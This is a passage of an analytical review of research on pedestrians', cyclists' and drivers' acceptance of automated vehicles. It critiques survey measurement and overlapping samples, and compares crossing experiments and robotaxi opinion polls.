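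How the researchers grouped respondents complicates the comparison further. They asked everyone which vehicles they had used on the road in the past 12 months. People who had used a bicycle got the cyclist questionnaire, and people who had used neither a bicycle nor a car got the pedestrian one. Of those who had used only a car, half got the driver questionnaire and half the pedestrian one. At least 87% of the "pedestrians" were therefore also car users, so the survey mostly compares car users told to think as pedestrians with car users told to think as drivers.

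The pedestrians and drivers differed in age and education, so differences in their answers cannot be attributed to the questions alone, as they could have been if chance had decided which car users got which questionnaire. The pedestrians were 36.1 years old on average and the drivers 43.0. Only about 59 of the pedestrians had used neither a car nor a bicycle, and even if all of them had been 18, the other pedestrians would have averaged about 39. Chance would rarely produce a four-year gap between groups of about 400. More of the pedestrians had also left education by the end of secondary school (38% against 25%).

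Age doesn't explain the pedestrians' lower intention, though. Intention among pedestrians was 0.013 points lower for each additional year of age, so if they had been as old as the drivers, their average would have been about 0.09 points lower and the gap slightly wider.

The three TPB constructs don't explain it either. Because a regression line passes through the averages, the published figures show what the pedestrian equation predicts for someone with the average driver's scores:

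4.19 + 0.252 × (4.50 − 4.40) + 0.618 × (3.94 − 3.79) + 0.157 × (4.24 − 5.23) = 4.15

The drivers' actual average was 5.01. Giving pedestrians the drivers' attitude, norm and control scores would not change the pedestrians' average, because their higher sense of control offsets their lower attitude and norm scores. TPB helps to explain why some pedestrians are more willing than others, but it accounts for none of the 0.82-point difference between pedestrians and drivers.

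Pedestrians felt more in control than drivers but had a lower intention to share the road with automated vehicles, which suggests that their different situations contributed to the gap. A pedestrian can always wait on the pavement, while a driver can't choose which vehicles share the road with her. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A driver's high intention may therefore mean only that she has to get to work, even if she dislikes automated vehicles.

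### When the car has to give way to everyone

Schrauth, Funk and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptance of conditionally automated cars from the perspective of different road user groups*, gave different road users situations that were more alike. Between December 2019 and February 2020 they surveyed people in France, Germany, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Australia and the United States, and analysed 5,827 responses. Respondents imagined meeting a Level 3 car in automated mode while travelling by the mode of transport they used most often in a working week. They always had the right of way. Pedestrians were about to use a crossing without traffic lights, and everyone else was approaching a junction where the car came from the left.

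Respondents then rated whether such cars would be easy to communicate with, cause problems and make roads safer, answering separately "as a pedestrian", "as a driver" and so on. The average of the three ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, measures acceptance.

| Main way of travelling | Respondents | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 1,441 | 3.03 |
| Bicycle | 350 | 3.11 |
| Motorcycle or similar | 138 | 3.22 |
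| Car | 3,898 | 3.15 |

Pedestrians again scored lowest, but only 0.12 points below drivers, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. The gap in Queensland was more than three times as large in standard deviations. Men and women differed by 0.22 points, and the gap between Spain (3.38) and the United States (2.92) was nearly four times the one between pedestrians and drivers.

The smaller gap would be expected if much of the Queensland difference came from comparing a crossing with a drive. But it may also reflect what was measured, because Schrauth and colleagues asked about opinions of the cars and Li and colleagues asked about intention. People may hold much the same opinion of a car whether they are walking or driving. Schrauth and colleagues' respondents also answered only as the kind of traveller they usually were, so pedestrians and drivers may have differed in ways unrelated to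 automated cars, a problem the Queensland survey partly avoided. After the regression adjusted for age, gender, education, social position and place of residence, among other things, the gap was 0.09.

The ranking of road user groups by acceptance can change depending on which variables a regression holds constant. Motorcyclists had the highest average acceptance, but once Schrauth and colleagues added trust and innovativeness to the regression, motorcyclists scored 0.21 points below comparable car drivers, while pedestrians scored 0.10 below. Motorcyclists trusted the cars more than most people did, and the regression compares them with car drivers who had similar trust. Trust correlates with acceptance at 0.71, and Schrauth and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales are worded similarly, so holding trust constant may remove part of the acceptance they wanted to explain.

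How cyclists compare with other road users also varies between surveys. In Queensland they had the most favourable attitudes, which Li and colleagues attribute to the harassment Australian cyclists suffer from motorists. In the seven countries they were less accepting than comparable drivers. Schrauth and colleagues also cite a survey by Pyrialakou and others (2020) in the Phoenix area of Arizona, where automated cars were already being tested on public roads. Respondents felt safer driving near an automated car than walking or cycling near one.

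### Whether the questions measure the same thing

All these comparisons assume measurement invariance, or that the questions work the same way in every role. The usual model of a survey answer shows what can go wrong:

answer = τ + λ × construct + error

Here λ is the item's loading and τ is its intercept, the answer expected from someone at the zero point of the construct. Researchers fit this model to all the groups at once and add restrictions step by step:

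1. The same items belong to the same constructs in every group. Without this, there is nothing to compare.
2. The loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how strongly a construct predicts intention in each group.
3. The intercepts are also equal. Only then can they compare the groups' average scores.

At each step, researchers check whether the restriction makes the model fit noticeably worse. A common rule is that the comparative fit index should not fall by more than 0.01.

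Suppose Ines feels equally capable walking and driving. She rates "It's mostly up to me whether I cross in front of the cars" at 6, because she can always wait. She rates "It's mostly up to me whether I drive near the cars" at 3, because she can't choose which vehicles surround her. The three-point difference comes from the items' intercepts. If many respondents are like her, we can learn little about how capable either group feels from the difference in control between pedestrians (5.23) and drivers (4.24).

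Neither Li and colleagues nor Schrauth and colleagues report a test of invariance. Both give Cronbach's alpha, which can't replace one, because if every driver's answers rose by a point, the drivers' average would rise by a point but their alpha would stay the same. Li and colleagues at least give alpha for each role. For control it is 0.74 among pedestrians and about 0.90 among cyclists and drivers, and for norm it is 0.57 among pedestrians and 0.77 among drivers. Such gaps can arise because one group's views vary more than another's, but unequal loadings would also produce them. With only two items each for norm and control, even an invariance test could hardly identify which item differed in meaning between groups.

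The problem is clearer in Li and colleagues' measure of risky behaviour. They asked about traffic violations, errors and positive behaviours (safe habits that go beyond the rules), then used an algorithm to split respondents in each role into low-risk and high-risk groups.

| Average score (1 to 6) | Pedestrians, low risk | Pedestrians, high risk | Drivers, low risk | Drivers, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
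| Violations | 1.76 | 3.61 | 1.49 | 2.14 |
| Errors | 1.35 | 2.27 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| Positive behaviours | 4.21 | 3.98 | 4.44 | 2.69 |

Li and colleagues found that high-risk drivers were less willing to share the road with automated cars (by 0.35 points), while risk made no difference among pedestrians. They suggest that pedestrians see no direct advantage in the cars, whatever their own behaviour. But "high risk" describes different conduct in the two groups. High-risk pedestrians are mainly people who break the rules, while high-risk drivers break them less often and stand out mostly for lacking good habits. The results therefore don't show that the same conduct affects drivers' willingness but not pedestrians'.

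A better study would randomly assign car users to one of several situations, such as crossing in front of an automated car on foot, driving across its path, walking beside its lane or driving beside it. Comparing crossing with moving alongside would show the effect of the situation, and comparing walking with driving would show the effect of the role. Another group would imagine riding in the automated car, so that the study also covered its actual users.

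### Two analyses of probably the same pedestrians

In the earlier Australian study of 485 pedestrians by Kaye and colleagues, control was the strongest predictor of crossing intention, but in the later Queensland analysis of 456 pedestrians it was the weakest.

The samples of 485 and 456 pedestrians probably overlap. Both studies have the same ethics approval number, used the survey firm Dynata and offered ten $50 vouchers. Participants in both walked an average of 4.0 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 4.2, and their average ages were 35.3 and 36.1. QUT's project page, *Exploring the Road Users' Receptivity to Share Roads with Highly Automated Vehicles*, describes a questionnaire based on TPB, TAM and UTAUT with 1,242 Australian participants. That is close to the combined total of 1,234 for the 485 pedestrians, 339 cyclists and 410 drivers. Counting the 456 pedestrians as separate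 people would bring the total to 1,690.

| | Earlier analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 485 | 456 |
| Weight of control | 0.388 | 0.125 |
| Weight of norm | 0.317 | 0.411 |
| Weight of attitude | 0.133 | 0.237 |
| Variance explained | 46.4% | 35.3% |
| Correlation between the two control items | 0.29 | About 0.58 |

The order may have changed because the two analyses probably used different control questions, although both used two. Leaving out a few dozen people could hardly have doubled the correlation between the two items (last row, calculated from alpha for the later analysis). The norm scores also seem to differ. Their average was 3.53 in the earlier analysis and 3.79 in the later one, and removing 29 people could not have raised it that much even if they had all given the lowest possible answer.

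Most of the change in the weights between the earlier and later analyses comes from control. Without control, the correlations published for the earlier analysis imply weights of 0.43 for norm and 0.26 for attitude, and an R² of about 36%, which are close to the later results. Control added 11 percentage points to R² in the earlier analysis but only about 1.5 in the later one. If the later control scale left out the item on confidence, whose wording overlaps with the intention items, that would explain most of the drop in control's apparent importance.

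Which predictor appears strongest therefore depends partly on which two questions the researchers chose. A city that read only the earlier paper might try to raise pedestrians' confidence, while one that read only the later paper might try to win over their families, even though the two papers had largely the same respondents. The later analysis also weakens the idea that control matters more to pedestrians than to users, since control had a small weight for both pedestrians and drivers. The evidence for norm is stronger because its weight was above 0.3 in both analyses, though norm has the measurement problems described earlier.

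*Cyclists perception and self-reported behaviour towards interacting with fully automated vehicles* (Li, Pooyan Afghari and colleagues, 2023) analysed 314 Australian cyclists. This sample probably overlaps with the 339 cyclists in the three-role survey, because the ethics approval number is the same and the average ages are close (39.4 and 39.7). In the 314-cyclist paper, cyclists who reported more errors on the road were more willing to share it with automated vehicles. In the three-role survey, the high-risk cyclists, who reported the most errors, scored 0.8 points lower on willingness. The three-role analysis combined errors with violations and positive behaviours, placed only 35 cyclists in the high-risk group, and measured willingness with two intention items. The 314-cyclist paper used a longer scale adapted from Deb's questionnaire.

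A meta-analysis of this literature should count papers that score the same people in different ways as one sample. Otherwise, it would treat their results as independent evidence and attribute the disagreement between them to differences between pedestrians.

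## From stated intention to behaviour in the street

Ajzen, Davis and Venkatesh all wanted to predict what people do. Almost every survey of pedestrians measures only what they intend to do, so it tests how well the theory predicts intention but not whether intention predicts behaviour.

### Why a questionnaire may predict crossing poorly

People often fail to do what they intend, but intention has a fair chance of predicting a purchase because buying is a single, slow decision. Pedestrians make quick crossing decisions several times a day. A crossing-intention score uses one number for all of them, even though the sensible choice depends each time on how far away the car is and how fast it is going.

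Suppose Petra crosses whenever a car is at least four seconds away, and Jonas needs five. An accurate questionnaire would score Petra as bolder. But if the gaps on their street are mostly under three seconds or over eight, the two will usually make the same choice. They differ only when a gap is between four and five seconds, which may be rare. An attitude can therefore be real and stable but have little effect on how people cross.

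Whether a pedestrian crosses also depends on how the car behaves, since even a wary pedestrian will cross if it brakes early, and most people who are enthusiastic about automated vehicles will wait if it keeps its speed.

Respondents may also misjudge their own beliefs and attitudes when they answer questions about an imagined situation. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) point to this problem, known as hypothetical bias, in *It's just another car driving*, and Ajzen has studied it too. People who have never encountered a driverless car have the least experience to base their answers on.

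### Deciding in front of a particular car

Experiments come closer to behaviour than surveys do, because participants respond to a vehicle at a given distance and speed. In *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality* (2019), Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues showed 55 people in Delft, most of them students, 360-degree videos of a campus road through a headset. Each of the 32 scenes ended with a vehicle two or four seconds away and the question "Would you cross?" The vehicle was a Volvo or an automated shuttle moving at 10 or 20 km/h, and half the scenes had a zebra crossing.

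Participants said yes in 55.2% of the scenes with the Volvo and 54.6% of those with the shuttle when it carried no sign. The gap and the type of crossing mattered much more than the vehicle. In the regression that included participants' trust in automated vehicles, a gap two seconds longer multiplied the odds of a yes by 3.5, a zebra crossing by 2.5, and one more point of trust by 1.4. A participant would need 6.6 more points of trust to make up for losing both the zebra crossing and the two extra seconds, but the scale runs only from 1 to 7. The effect of trust was also no longer significant (p = 0.06) when the researchers measured the gap in metres instead of seconds.

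Perceived control predicted decisions far better. In the first 11 scenes, participants rated how easy it would be to cross "in this way" and whether they were able to. These ratings correlated at 0.74 with their decisions, and one more point of control multiplied the odds of a yes by about nine. This is weaker support for TPB than it appears, because participants gave the ratings seconds after deciding and may partly have been justifying their answers. The zebra crossing also stopped predicting decisions once the regression included control, which suggests that people felt in control largely because the scene was favourable. A general questionnaire can't measure that kind of control because it doesn't specify a scene.

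Nuñez Velasco and colleagues' experiment measured only what people said they would do. They cite earlier research in which the shortest gap pedestrians accepted was between five and nine seconds, yet their participants said they would cross in more than half of the scenes, with gaps of two or four seconds. The vehicles' low speeds may explain part of this difference, but participants also faced no risk when answering in a headset.

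Dey, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation*, showed 60 people videos of a BMW and a Renault Twizy, a very small electric car. They presented each car as either human-driven or automated. Participants indicated whether they would cross at distances from 45 metres down to 1.5 metres. Knowing whether a human was driving made no significant difference at any distance, and the decision depended mainly on whether the car slowed down. The car's appearance mattered only when its movement left it unclear what the car would do, and a futuristic look then made people less confident.

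Attitudes could affect when people cross even if the average difference is zero. People who trust automation might cross a little earlier in front of an automated car and people who distrust it a little later, so that the two effects cancel out. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the effect of automation depends on each participant's trust, and they would need far more than 60 participants.

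### A human-driven car in disguise

In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018) used a real car on a closed road. A man in the driver's seat of a Toyota Prius read a newspaper or looked away while the passenger drove with a joystick. In some runs, the car had "self-driving" signs. The 24 participants, aged 19 to 30, stood at the kerb and stepped backward at the last moment they would still have crossed. The ethics committees did not allow them to step onto the road.

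In the video recordings, participants stepped back when the car was on average about 20 metres away. Neither this distance nor stress, which averaged 2.7 out of 10, differed significantly between the disguised car and the same joystick-driven car with an attentive "driver". Yet most participants noticed the differences in appearance and said these had influenced them. Their accounts didn't match their measured decisions, even though they gave them within an hour of the event. Survey respondents, who predict their decisions years ahead, are in a weaker position to describe them accurately.

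The disguise worked only partly. Of the 20 people with usable answers, nine thought the car had driven itself in at least some runs, and nine thought a person had driven it throughout. The experiment therefore shows that newspapers and signs had little effect on young adults, many of whom did not believe the car was driving itself.

### Whether attitudes add anything to distance

Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker (2020), in *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles*, had 60 volunteers press a key to make an on-screen figure cross a one-lane road to catch a train. The cars approached at 40 km/h, and participants knew the black ones were automated. In the first round, automated and human-driven cars shared the road. In the second, all the cars were automated and showed a green light if they were going to stop and a red one if not. The table gives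 the share of participants who crossed before the car had stopped.

| Time until the car would arrive | Mixed traffic | Automated cars only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 33% | 45% |
| 5 seconds | 76% | 86% |
| 7 seconds | 92% | 98% |

A pedestrian needs about three seconds to clear the lane, so participants who had five or seven seconds could cross without any help from the car. Trust should have mattered mainly when they had three.

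In mixed traffic, participants crossed in front of automated cars more often than in front of human-driven ones (70% against 63%), unlike in the experiments with videos and the disguised Prius. Razmi Rad and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire beforehand to measure their trust in automated vehicles and their tendency to break rules as pedestrians. They conclude that both can help explain crossing decisions, in addition to distance and zebra crossings.

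That conclusion depends on how they analysed the data. Each participant made 15 decisions in the first round, which gives 900 in all, but trust differs only between 60 people. If two decisions by the same person correlate at ρ, then m decisions from each of n people carry about as much information on trust as

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent decisions. With a ρ of 0.3, the 900 decisions would be worth about 173. In the regressions that allowed each person to have her own baseline, neither trust nor rule-breaking was significant. Both became significant only when the regressions treated all the decisions as independent, which makes estimates look more certain than they are. Distance and zebra crossings were significant either way.

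The evidence for rule-breaking is a little firmer in that the researchers had a reason to leave out personal baselines, which were not significant in the analysis of the red light. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on rule-breaking had about 1.5 times the odds of stepping out and forcing the car to stop when it showed the red light. But only 33 of the 60 participants had understood the lights correctly, so some of those who stepped out may not have known they were defying a signal.

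In the second round, participants also caused 17 collisions in 720 crossings, 14 of them at a zebra crossing with the car three seconds away. Razmi Rad and colleagues explain that participants did not expect an automated car to keep its speed there. This is a simulated case of overtrust, based on a belief about zebra crossings that a general trust score would not measure.

Ye and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a virtual-reality experiment that Dommes and others (2021) ran in Versailles. The 60 participants generally hesitated in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a human-driven car approached in the far lane, they tended to accept shorter gaps.

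Trust predicts behaviour better when people rate the car they are dealing with. For *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2019), Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues had 30 people, nearly all students, cross in virtual reality in front of automated cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively. Participants' trust depended on how the car drove and whether the crossing had traffic lights. It correlated strongly with how close they let the car come, where they looked and how long they spent jaywalking. These correlations fit Ajzen's rule about matching measures, but they can't show that a trust score from a survey months earlier would predict behaviour as well, since part of the trust here was a reaction to the car's driving.

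### Real vehicles

Razmi Rad and colleagues describe a field experiment by Rothenbücher and others (2016), in which 67 pedestrians encountered a car that appeared to have no driver. They mostly behaved as they would with any car, and some hesitated only when it moved oddly. The experiment observed pedestrians outside a laboratory, but a hidden person was driving the car.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), participants competed for the right of way with a vehicle that really drove itself. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle won 43%. In about a quarter of these moments, the pedestrian slowed down at once. The vehicle hit nobody, but the human operator made three emergency stops. Participants reported that they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. Even real behaviour in front of a real automated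 vehicle may therefore differ from behaviour in front of an empty robotaxi.

### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

Chang and colleagues came closest to combining a pedestrian questionnaire with real driverless traffic. Their 33 participants repeatedly crossed the road among buses, trucks, ordinary cars and robotaxis while a drone 50 metres up recorded everyone's path. Participants rated their trust in automated vehicles before and after the crossings, but completed Deb's receptivity questionnaire only afterwards.

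The experiment doesn't show whether receptivity predicts crossing. Chang and colleagues recorded the crossings but analysed only trust, so they don't report which participants accepted shorter gaps or waited longer. Participants also gave their receptivity scores after crossing, so the scores could not count as predictions. A person who had just spent 20 minutes crossing safely would probably agree more readily that she would feel safe crossing.

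Trust rose more among participants who scored higher on interaction, the part of the questionnaire that is mostly about crossing. Each additional point on interaction was associated with 0.69 more points of trust before the crossings and 0.82 more afterwards, on a six-point trust scale.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the cars' good performance strengthened what people already thought of them. A simpler explanation is that participants answered the interaction questions and the second set of trust questions in the same sitting. Those answers should correlate more closely than answers given before and after the crossings, even if prior impressions had no influence on how trust grew.

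The rise in trust is plausible, although the before-and-after difference was not significant on its own in the final model (p = 0.2). That p-value appears to apply to someone with an interaction score of zero, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7, so it is weak evidence against a rise. A bigger limitation is that no comparison group crossed the same road without robotaxis or answered the trust questions twice without crossing. The cars also always responded safely, so the experiment did not test how a failure affects trust.

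The drone recordings could support a better test. Researchers could survey people a few weeks before they come to the crossing, then check whether receptivity predicts the gaps they accept in front of robotaxis better than it predicts the gaps they accept in front of ordinary cars.

### What people in robotaxi cities report

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operated. The interviews took place before the article's submission in April 2024, when the cars were much less common than now. Most interviewees knew the cars well. Of the 34 who said how often they met them on foot, 26 met them at least once a week. The table counts the interviewees who mentioned each response, and one person could mention several.

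| Response to the cars | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious around them | 19 |
| Waiting and letting the car pass | 17 |
| Resisting them, for example by criticising them online, taking another route, protesting or attacking | 14 |
| Taking advantage of them, for example by cutting them off or stepping out in front | 10 |

Some interviewees described what they do as drivers or cyclists. The numbers also don't represent the general population, since seven interviewees came from an online forum for self-driving enthusiasts and more than 80% of those who gave their education had a degree. But they were recalling what they had done, which is better evidence than a guess about a car they have never seen.

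The ten who exploited the cars had learned how the cars behave. One, who described stepping off the kerb at the last second to make them stop, said, "It has gotten really fun to play with them." Such a person would score high on crossing intention and control, and probably on expecting the car to detect him. At the other extreme, an interviewee who did not trust the cars to see her preferred to wait for them to go. Despite weekly contact with the cars, the interviewees still crossed in different ways.

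Riding in the cars also affected how people crossed. One frequent passenger said she knew the cars would stop for her on foot because she had ridden in them so often. Acceptance as a passenger can therefore carry over to the street for people who have both ridden in the cars and encountered them as pedestrians, although surveys of older Americans found groups who liked the cars in one role and disliked them in the other.

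Nineteen interviewees expressed trust, 19 expressed distrust, and 24 described becoming familiar with the cars. One of them said he no longer worried about crossing because the cars had repeatedly stopped. He also described a car that failed to slow down while he was jogging across a side street. A near miss doesn't always destroy trust, although this one might have if it had been his first encounter.

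People without such experience had still heard news reports. Media reports or stories of fatal crashes came up in 28 interviews, and most were about Tesla's partially automated system, which requires an attentive driver. If people judge robotaxis by crashes of a different system, a survey can record a fall in trust unrelated to how the robotaxis drive.

### Opinion before and after the cars arrive

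In San Francisco, net favourability towards autonomous vehicles (the share in favour minus the share against) rose from −7% in September 2023 to +38% in July 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) by GrowSF, a local advocacy group. Its later article *Everybody loves Waymo* puts support at 67%, up from 44% in 2023. Of the supporters who explained their view, 30% said that the cars are safer than human drivers. GrowSF attributes the rise to greater familiarity, and the earlier scepticism to incidents, particularly those involving the robotaxi company Cruise.

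GrowSF campaigns on local issues and favours the cars, so the wording of its polls deserves caution, and it has no polls from before the cars appeared. In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called the cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's report *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The mixed-feelings option may account for much of the gap between 42% and 67%.

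The Chronicle's respondents differed by political identity. Among moderates, 54% were in favour and 10% against, while among progressives 25% were in favour and 30% against. Both groups encounter the same cars, and none of the acceptance theories has a construct for politics.

National opinion has not followed San Francisco's. UPI reported that 13% of Americans in an October 2025 Gallup poll considered driverless cars the safest option, down from 18% in 2018. If a change in the national mood had caused San Francisco's shift, opinion elsewhere should have moved the same way. The polls' questions and dates differ, but the contrast suggests that living with the cars helped change opinion in San Francisco.

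Comparing people who have ridden in driverless cars with people who haven't is a poorer way to study exposure, because people who were already comfortable with the cars are more likely to take a ride. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 Americans, these figures imply about 68 comfortable people, of whom 20 have ridden, and 932 others, of whom 30 have. If comfortable people were about nine times as likely to try a driverless car, the whole difference would appear even if no ride had changed anyone's mind.

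Pedestrians have much less choice than passengers about their exposure to automated vehicles, because the operator decides where the cars go. Studying a city's residents is therefore a better way to measure the effect of exposure than studying passengers, provided that the residents do encounter the cars. In Los Angeles County, only about 5% of residents had taken a driverless ride in the previous year, according to LAist's report on a USC Schaeffer Center (2026) survey of 1,280 residents, conducted between February and May 2026. Many others will have encountered the cars only on foot or from their own car, and some will not have encountered them at all because the county is so large.

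The effect of a well-publicised collision is harder to isolate. GrowSF's 2023 poll came just before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street that October, so its figures don't show how far opinion fell afterwards or how quickly it recovered. Repeating Liu and colleagues' survey of older pedestrians in Wuhan would show whether the vehicle failures there changed people's willingness to walk on those roads as well as their attitude to the cars.

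People's liking for the cars and their willingness to use them can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) shows that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while the share who would consider using it rose. A researcher with only one of these measures would have concluded that acceptance was either rising or falling.

### What a survey before launch can tell a city

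Toronto residents are willing to let Waymo test its cars, but only with a human driver behind the wheel, according to a poll described by Wilson (2026) in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*. In London, most people feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars but tend to believe that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, as YouGov found for *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

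Such polls can help a council with decisions it has to make now. Toronto's answer shows which condition residents care about, and the council could write it into a testing permit. A first survey also gives the city a baseline if it later repeats the questions. An operator could learn from the results which neighbourhoods or groups need more information about how its cars behave.

A survey taken before launch is much weaker as a forecast. San Francisco's net favourability moved by 45 points in under two years, so Toronto's current survey results are a poor guide to its opinion in 2028, and an even poorer one to how people will cross the street. An operator would learn more from its cars' recordings of when pedestrians step out, and of the car's distance and speed when they do.

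Defenders of attitude surveys can reply that the surveys were never meant to predict the second at which someone steps off the kerb. Kevin Harkin treats acceptance as a process with several dimensions, which people express through attitudes as well as intentions. Residents decide over weeks or months whether to support a permit, complain to the city or walk to work by another street. Those decisions are much more like a purchase than a crossing is, so people's intentions should match their behaviour more closely. Some of the concerns behind these decisions don't arise at the kerb. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that Americans had doubts about the cars' effect on driving and delivery jobs.

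The reply is a good defence of questions about approval and avoidance, and the 14 interviewees who resisted or avoided the cars show that people do respond in these ways. It doesn't defend questionnaires whose outcome is crossing intention, including the one Kaye and colleagues used to compare TPB, TAM and UTAUT. It also assumes, without a test, that people who say they would avoid automated vehicles will change their route. The Dresden researchers asked Munich residents whether they would avoid the vehicles, but they asked before the cars arrived. Following the same residents after a launch would test the assumption, and would also identify people who are missing from the cars' recordings because they no longer walk there.
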